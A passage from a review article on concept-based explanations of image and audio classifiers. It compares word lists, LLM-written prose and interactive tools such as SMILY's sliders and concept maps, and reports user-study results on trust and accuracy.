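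This is good evidence for clips combined with cues, but weaker evidence for the cues themselves. No group had the cues without the clips. Both p-values also come from comparisons with people who had no explanation, and Zhang and Lim don't report a direct test of whether adding the cues to the clips made a difference. Participants' comments were mixed. One said the cues helped them decide which qualities of the voice to listen for. In the preliminary study, though, another found the cue pattern "too abstract to use for comparison", and a third said the clips helped more than the text, which mostly reinforced a decision.

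### What words keep and what they lose

The main advantage of a word is that people can use it away from the model. A team can discuss "coffee table" in a meeting, record its weight in an audit and check whether the weight changed after retraining. Experts can also compare a named concept with what they know. The doctor in Kim and colleagues' retinopathy study could object to the influence of one type of aneurysm on the mildest grade because the explanation named that type.

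People also seem to like explanations of this kind. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), which studied users of the bird identification app Merlin, as evidence that people prefer concepts to heat maps and examples because concepts resemble human reasoning. But the study used mock-up explanations, so the preference can't depend on whether an explanation was faithful to the model.

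A word helps readers check an explanation only if they can perceive what it names. Zhang and Lim's participants compared speaking rate and shrillness between clips more accurately than pauses or variation in pitch. An explanation that relied on pauses would have been harder for them to verify, even if the network did use pauses.

Words lose information about degree. In the bedroom list, a strip of sky at the edge of a window adds 1.3, as much as a wall of glass with a view of the sky. "Higher pitch" could mean a barely audible difference or a large one. A number can restore some of this information if it measures how much of the concept is in the particular input. The weight on the list doesn't measure this, because it is the same for every photograph.

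Word lists also don't show where a concept appears in the image. "Chair" could refer to one beside the bed or one in a picture on the wall. More precise names, such as "chair beside bed", would preserve the location, but each would need its own examples and make the list longer. Adding a map for each concept, as Elisha and colleagues do, is the obvious alternative, but the result for voices suggests that extra detail can distract people from the words.

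Patterns are probably the hardest thing to put on a list. Several listeners in the preliminary study recognised surprise from a tone that rose at the end of the sentence, as in a question, and one recognised sadness from a tone that fell. None of the six cues captures this. Playing a sentence backwards would turn a rising tone into a falling one but leave the average pitch and pitch range unchanged. A concept called "rising tone" would cover that case, but only because people can name the pattern. They recognise many others, such as a friend's voice, without being able to describe them.

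### Lists rewritten as prose

A language model can turn a weighted list into fluent sentences, which readers tend to rate highly. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) studied fake online reviews and found that people rated explanations written by a language model above highlighted words on all six measures of quality. The standardised effects ranged from 0.66 for mental effort to 1.29 for ease of understanding (0.8 is conventionally considered large).

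In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven explanation charts, with and without text by GPT-5.6 Sol. Several charts ranked features by importance, much as a concept list does. The text raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. People with the least experience of such charts gained the most.

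But the study didn't test whether people understood the model any better. The text also did more than explain the charts, because the language model was prompted to mention improvements in accuracy where they were available. For a circuit board inspection system, the text stated that the system's heat maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That information could increase a reader's trust even if they had learned nothing from the chart.

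Tests of how people use the text are less encouraging. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had 320 people predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned above a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, and three quarters also saw its written reasons, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations did not significantly change people's accuracy. People followed the predictions more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong. The explanations justified GPT-4o's own predictions and were not based on a list of concepts, so they may have been less informative than a rewritten list.

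*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that case. It used a model that forecasts a household's electricity use, with a numerical contribution for each input, such as the previous week's consumption. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 rewrote these contributions as prose. In one task, judges estimated the size of the forecast's error. They were right 41.7% of the time when given the numbers and the model's general accuracy, and 39.2% when also given the prose, which is not a significant difference. The prose didn't improve the judges' accuracy in any of the other four tasks. Overall, it raised their confidence, but so did placebo text, which suggests that having an explanation mattered more than its content. When the inputs were unlike the training data, the prose seemed to make judges less likely to notice that the forecast was unreliable.

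The judges were the same two language models, though, so the experiment shows only that the prose didn't help them. A language model can easily read a table of numbers, but the prose might help a person who struggles with the table. Testing this would require giving the same tasks to human readers.

Some evidence also favours keeping the list. Shi and colleagues compared their bottleneck model's concept explanations with free-text answers from two vision-language models about why an image belonged to its class. The concept explanations won 88.7% of 5,000 comparisons against LLaVA 1.5 and 65.8% against Llama 3.2. However, the criterion was which explanation contained more informative visual concepts, which suits a list, and both vision-language models are now old.

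High trust is a poor goal for either format. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested six kinds of explanation chart for biased models. People understood the charts better when they showed the size and direction of each feature's effect. Those who understood more tended to have less trust, largely because they also perceived more bias. An analyst who adds prose to a list should therefore still show the signed weights. The most useful test is whether readers notice when the model is wrong. Bogani and colleagues found that six plain words, without prose, helped people notice when a model was wrong about emails.

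## Presenting the explanation as an interactive visual tool

If a printed list gives "fused glands" a large weight, the reader can't find out from it where those glands are or what would happen if they were less fused. An interactive tool lets the reader change something and see the result. Chromik and Butz's review of 91 publications, *Human-XAI Interaction*, adopts a distinction between static explanations, which stay the same whatever the reader does, and interactive ones, which let people ask for more detail or another kind of explanation.

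Concept vectors are well suited to interactive visual tools because the same vector can shift an image's activations, mark where a concept appears, or rank a collection of images.

### From a concept vector to a slider

SMILY, the image search tool that Cai and colleagues built for pathologists, turns concept vectors into sliders. A pathologist who is unsure about a tissue sample submits an image of it, and SMILY finds similar images from past patients, along with their diagnoses. A neural network converts each image into 128 numbers, called its embedding, and the results page shows the 15 or so images whose embeddings are closest to the submitted image's.

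The closest images overall may not be the most useful, so the sliders let a pathologist ask for images with more or less of one feature, such as fused glands.

To make the sliders, pathologists listed features that matter for diagnosing prostate cancer, and two of them marked which features appeared in 100 images. A linear classifier then learned a vector v for each feature. Setting a slider to +0.5 moves the query's embedding q to

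q′ = q + 0.5v

and the software searches again from the new position. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, the query is at (1, 1) and the vector for fused glands is (0.6, 0.8). The slider moves the query to (1.3, 1.4). A past case at (1, 0.8) was 0.20 away and is now 0.67 away, while one at (1.4, 1.6) was 0.72 away and is now 0.22 away. The second case therefore replaces the first at the top of the results.

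SMILY's sliders steer a search rather than explain a classifier's decision, because SMILY gives no diagnosis that fused glands could make more or less likely. To explain a classifier, a slider would have to shift the activations in one of the classifier's layers and display the new class score. SMILY's sliders do show what the vector itself means, since each setting brings up real tissue images that lie in that direction.

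Pathologists who tried early versions expected the low end of the "fused glands" slider to show separate glands, but it sometimes showed no glands at all. This was probably because the non-concept examples were randomly selected from images without fused glands, and some of these would have contained no glands. Cai and colleagues responded by training relative vectors against the opposite feature. A slider for such a vector could have a label at each end, such as "separate glands" and "fused glands".

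### Checking that a slider changes the right feature

Cai and colleagues first tested whether each slider changed how much of its named concept appeared in the search results. They used four concepts: the amount of supporting tissue, overstaining with the dye eosin, fused glands and tubular glands. For each concept, they ran ten searches with and without the slider. Two pathologists then rated on a seven-point scale how much of the concept the results contained, without knowing which results came from the slider.

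The average rating was 5.4 with the slider and 2.6 without it, and the slider's results contained more of the concept in 99% of cases. SMILY also lets users mark a few good results and search for more like them. This method raised the rating from 2.8 to 4.6, and its results contained more of the concept in 82% of cases. It also had more side effects, probably because the search matches all the other features of the marked examples as well.

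These ratings show that the intended feature increased, but other features could have increased with it. In a second test, another pathologist tried to identify the concept behind each vector from its images, without being told its name. For most vectors, the pathologist identified the concept and named no others. For "fused glands", though, the guesses included three other concepts, two of which tend to occur with fused glands biologically.

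One person's guesses about a few vectors are limited evidence, but the test takes little effort and can show when a vector also changes other features. The ratings can miss this, because a vector that raises fused glands and three other features could still score 5.4 for fused glands. Cai and colleagues suggest adding images that only resemble the concept to the non-concept examples. For fused glands, these could include the benign tissue with small dots that appeared at the slider's maximum setting.

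### More trust, with no measurable gain in accuracy

The main study compared SMILY with a conventional search tool that showed only a ranked grid of similar images. Twelve pathologists, who averaged about ten years' experience after training, each diagnosed six prostate images, three with each tool. Cai and colleagues chose images on which pathologists had previously disagreed. The SMILY version included the sliders, search by example and a cropping tool, so the results apply to all three together and not to the sliders alone.

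| Rating from 1 to 7 | SMILY | Conventional tool |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the images for diagnosis | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Effort | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Trust: the system is capable | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Trust: the system is benevolent | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| Would use it in practice | 5.6 | 2.7 |

All five differences were statistically significant, and all 12 pathologists preferred SMILY. But diagnostic accuracy (p = 0.55) and confidence (p = 0.7) did not differ significantly.

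The study was too small to show that accuracy stayed the same. Pathologists made only 36 diagnoses with each tool. If about 70% were correct, the standard error of the difference would be roughly 11 percentage points, so SMILY could have made pathologists noticeably more or less accurate without the study detecting it. Cai and colleagues say that finding subtle differences would take a full clinical trial.

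The rise in trust matters because people who trust a tool more tend to rely more on its results, including misleading ones. Some of the extra trust was deserved, since the sliders found more of the requested features. But the largest gap was in benevolence, which may come from the feeling of being in control. A slider with a badly learned vector responds just as readily as one with a good vector. Chromik and Butz describe one study in which explanations with no content still gave people a soothing sense of understanding, and another which found that the interfaces people prefer may not give the best performance.

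Control also creates a risk of confirmation bias. Pathologists felt reassured when each refinement brought up more images with the diagnosis they had in mind, but this reassurance is partly circular. Greater gland fusion suggests the higher of two cancer grades, so raising the "fused glands" slider tends to bring up more cases of that grade whatever the patient has. One participant worried about this and asked how much of the result came from their own interpretation. Cai and colleagues found no evidence of worse decisions, but they suggest that the software could highlight refinements the user hasn't tried. Returning every slider to zero before counting the diagnoses in the results would also help.

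### Experiments on the algorithm

The pathologists also used SMILY in a way its designers had not planned. When a search returned something odd, they came up with theories about what the algorithm had detected and used the tool to test them, though nobody confirmed whether the theories were right. For example, one pathologist suspected that a second gland in the image was responsible and wanted to crop it out and search again.

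When the results kept including a diagnosis that the pathologists hadn't considered, they often had to work out whether the algorithm was wrong or they had missed something. Some removed the feature they suspected and repeated the search. If the odd results disappear, that feature was probably the cause. If they remain, the tissue is worth re-examining.

The sliders were particularly useful for borderline cases. Pathologists could move "fused glands" up and down to view a range of past cases with their diagnoses, then judge where the new case belonged. The slider names also reminded them of features they might otherwise have forgotten, although one participant said the tools made them think "maybe too much". A change to a slider took a median of 15 seconds, compared with 86 seconds for a search by example.

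### Filtering, pointing and editing

In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) studied interactive explanations of a classifier's predictions by showing 24 people mock-up explanations for a model that identifies birds. The participants ranged from beginners to experts in both machine learning and birds, and all had academic or research affiliations. Mock-ups let the researchers control what each person saw, but they can't show whether interaction helps people find a real model's mistakes.

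The static concept explanation was a bar chart of concepts and their importance, with a line through the names of those absent from the photograph. The researchers added one kind of interaction at a time:

- A filter hid concepts below an importance that the user chose with a slider.
- An overlay put a dot on the relevant part of the bird when the user pointed at a concept.
- An editor had six menus, each of which could change one part of the bird, such as turning a red wing blue. The picture changed, and the prediction and explanation changed with it where the edit affected them.

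Participants also saw heat maps and explanations based on typical image regions, each in the same four forms. They had about two minutes with each display and had to identify the most and least important parts of the bird.

Participants found it easier to connect image regions with names using overlays than any of the other three forms, and they preferred overlays to static displays and editing. The preference ratings combined all three types of explanation, so they don't show how much overlays help with concepts in particular. There was no significant difference in how well participants thought they understood the model.

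Editing got a more mixed response. The static concept explanations had confused 16 of the 24 participants, and six people used the editor to correct their misunderstanding. One worked out what the crossed-out names meant by changing the colour of a part and watching the bar chart. The crossed-out names were confusing in a similar way to "−1.5 coffee table" in the bedroom list. Twenty participants found editing useful for getting a general idea of how the model worked.

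But 12 participants found editing overwhelming. Six menus with two options each give 64 possible birds, and one edit could change several bars at once. In 61 of 72 trials, participants coped by changing one part at a time and undoing each change before trying the next.

Panigrahi and colleagues suggest that the tool allow only one edit at a time. This would reduce the 64 birds to the original and six edited versions. But single edits can hide a concept's effect. Suppose a model predicts "cardinal" if a bird has either a red crest or a red breast. If a bird has both, changing only one leaves the prediction the same, so each looks irrelevant, although changing both would change the prediction. A tool could start with single edits and offer pairs to users who want them.

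A working editor would also have to run the real model on realistic pictures. As in the causal tests described earlier, an image generator that changes the wing might change the background too. Panigrahi and colleagues add that people might keep editing until the explanation matches what they already believed.

There is some evidence that this kind of exploration is worthwhile. Chromik and Butz describe an interface that let people change an applicant's details and see the effect on a university admissions model's prediction. Using it improved their understanding of the model but took them longer. The interface used a short table of facts, which is much easier to edit than a photograph.

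### Maps of where the network found a concept

A real overlay needs some way to find the concept in the photograph. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, compute its location from the concept vector. They give each grid in the layer one weight, the average of the vector's entries for that grid. The value of the map at a position is then

M = max(0, Σ pᵢFᵢ)

where pᵢ is the weight for grid i and Fᵢ is that grid's activation at the position. With two grids and weights of 0.6 and 0.8 for stripes, a position on a zebra's flank with activations (7, 1) gets a value of 5. A position on the grass with activations (2, −3) gets −1.2, which becomes 0.

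The software then uses the example images to rescale the map, so that a given brightness means the same thing in every photograph. A typical high value in the non-concept examples becomes 0, and a typical high value in the concept examples becomes 1. If those two values are 1 and 6, the flank's value of 5 becomes 0.8.

The map shows where the network detected the concept, whichever class it predicted. To measure importance, De Santis and colleagues use integrated gradients to divide a class's logit among the activations. They keep the positive contributions and give more weight to grids that respond to the concept and to positions where the map is bright. In one example, a network mistook an ox for a dalmatian, and "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian score. A reader can then check the map to see which part of the ox the network treated as spotted. The importance values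 for different concepts can overlap, so adding those for "car" and "wheel" would count some of the evidence twice.

They tested the method with a stricter version of the caption experiment by Kim and colleagues. They trained five networks on pictures of cucumbers, taxis and zebras, with letter tags on 0% to 100% of the pictures. They then tested each network on pictures with the wrong tags to see whether a tag could override the picture. The method's importance scores closely followed the networks' accuracy. Ordinary TCAV scores were high for both the pictures and the tags in every network trained with tags, even as accuracy fell.

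The network trained with tags on every picture ignored the zebras' "Z" and labelled anything without a "C" or a "T" as a zebra. The method correctly gave the "Z" almost no importance, but no map could highlight the real reason for the label, because the two missing tags had no location in the picture.

A map is still one of the easiest ways to spot a badly learned vector. If the map for "car" highlights the road, anyone can see the problem without knowing what a vector is. Maps work less well for small parts, because the late layer of ResNet50 discussed earlier has only 49 positions. That is enough to separate a car from the road, but perhaps not a bird's eye from its beak. Earlier layers give finer maps, but De Santis and colleagues found that the network did not recognise "car" well there. A map also can't separate concepts that occupy the same place, such as spots and strong contrast on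 the ox.

ConEx, a method by Elisha and colleagues, makes similar maps without requiring anyone to collect examples. It computes each vector from the image regions that show the concept, instead of from whole photographs. To weight each concept in the combined map, it blanks out the region where the concept appears and measures the relative drop in the class's probability. If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the weight is (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.75. The weight measures the effect of removing the whole region, so "yellow beak" and "curved beak" would get almost the same value, since blanking out either one removes the beak.

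Elisha and colleagues asked 58 people to look at a photograph with one concept highlighted and choose the matching concept from five candidates. People were right 72% of the time with ConEx and 58% with ACE, compared with 20% for guessing. People could usually recognise what a map referred to, but the study didn't test whether this helped them understand or question a prediction. Both ConEx and Visual-TCAV make maps only for convolutional networks. In vision transformers, the activations for one patch can carry information from other patches, which makes the concept's location on a map less reliable.

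### Why the map needs a name

When an explanation highlights a region without naming a feature, people may guess the reason themselves. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a system that highlights the lower left of a skin lesion. A dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature there will assume that the system used it, although the system may have responded to a ruler or a pen mark in the same area. The system developed in the paper names the feature and marks the region. Dermatologists were more confident in their diagnoses and trusted the system more when it gave these explanations than when it gave only a predicted diagnosis.

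A later study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), also found a gain in accuracy. In it, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images of melanomas and moles. Their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles) was 79.9% when they saw only the predicted diagnosis and 82.7% when they also saw named features and marked regions, a significant increase (p = 0.013). Individual results varied a lot: 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

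This is better evidence than SMILY's that a concept-based display can improve decisions. However, the dermatologists always saw the explanations in the second round, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the same images again. The study also compared explanations with no explanations, so it supports combining words with locations but doesn't show that interaction helps.

### Exploring hundreds of concepts

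Maps and sliders work when someone already knows which concepts to examine, but Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) built *ConceptExplainer* for people who don't. They ran ACE on 143 classes of everyday photographs and got 1,211 concepts, each a group of similar image patches with a TCAV score for its class. The software groups related concepts and displays them as tiles on a map. A user can start with the whole map, move to a class such as "zebra", and then open a single photograph to see which concepts affected the model's prediction.

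Ten people without expertise in deep learning tried the tool in sessions that averaged 86 minutes. They generally found it easy to use, and at least two noticed, unprompted, that some photographs labelled "tiger cat" showed tigers. A list of words would not have revealed this error, because finding it required looking at the photographs.

Participants also got stuck trying to make sense of some groups of patches that had no recognisable theme. Four people found it hard to locate a concept in a photograph, a problem that overlays address. Three were puzzled by individual predictions, and one asked why an image could have strongly positive concepts for its class and still be misclassified.

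The sensitivities the interface displays don't show whether another class scores higher. For example, an image can have concepts with positive sensitivities for "tiger cat" and still get a higher score for "tiger". Showing the scores and concepts for both classes side by side might fix this, but better graphics would not.

Other tools start from the network's internal units. *ConceptTracer* (2026) lets users search for a concept and see which neurons respond to it most strongly and most selectively, with a p-value for each neuron-concept pair. *ConceptViz* (2025) helps users explore the patterns that a sparse autoencoder finds in a language model and test them with new inputs. In one example, a user interested in superheroes found a pattern that responded to Harry Potter and similar entertainment franchises but not to Hercules, so "superhero" would have been the wrong name for it. All 12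 participants in the *ConceptViz* user study were computer science students with experience of language-model research, so it is unclear how well other people would manage with the tool.

### Choosing between a list and an interactive tool

None of these studies gave one group a list of words and another group an interactive tool for the same real model and task. Panigrahi and colleagues come closest, but their explanations were mock-ups and they mainly measured opinions. The tasks in the other studies range from guessing a scene to diagnosing cancer, so comparing their scores can't show which format is better. The comparison below is therefore a judgement based on what each format lets people do.

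| | List of words | Interactive visual tool |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Recording an explanation, discussing it, comparing two versions of a model | Finding a concept in an image, viewing borderline cases, testing a suspected cause |
| User | Anyone who knows the words, if the list is short | Overlays suit most people, while editing and large concept maps need more time or guidance |
| Effort for the user | Seconds for a short list, but the user has to find each concept in the image | Seconds for one overlay or slider change, but an hour or more for open exploration |
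| Effort for the developer | Low once the scores exist | Higher, since a slider needs a large image collection and an editor needs realistic edits |
| Badly learned vector | Usually hidden if the name is plausible | Often visible, if the images separate the concept from its usual companions |

The last row is the strongest argument for interactive tools. The "car" vector responds mostly to roads, but a list might give "car" a large weight for the class "taxi", and nobody would object. Readers of a list become suspicious only when a concept's name is odd, like the dogs in the explanation of corn fields. A map would highlight the road, a search slider would bring up empty roads, and removing the car from the photograph would barely change the score along the vector. But the user has to make these checks, and the images have to include roads without cars.

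Lists have an advantage in audits because they stay the same, whereas two people using the same interactive tool on the same model can look at different images and reach different conclusions. Anyone who reports a finding from an interactive tool should save the images and settings that produced it, along with the searches that didn't support it.

For most readers, the best design is probably a short list of concept names, with a map that appears when the reader points at one. Panigrahi and colleagues recommend a default view that is useful without any interaction, and Chromik and Butz recommend showing more detail only on request. The tool can then offer sliders and editing to people who have to check the vectors.

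Researchers could fairly easily test the two formats directly. They could take a real classifier, deliberately compute one of its concept vectors from the wrong images, and show the explanation to one group as a list and to another as a list with maps. They could then count how many people in each group noticed the faulty concept and how many wrongly rejected a good one, and measure how long they took.
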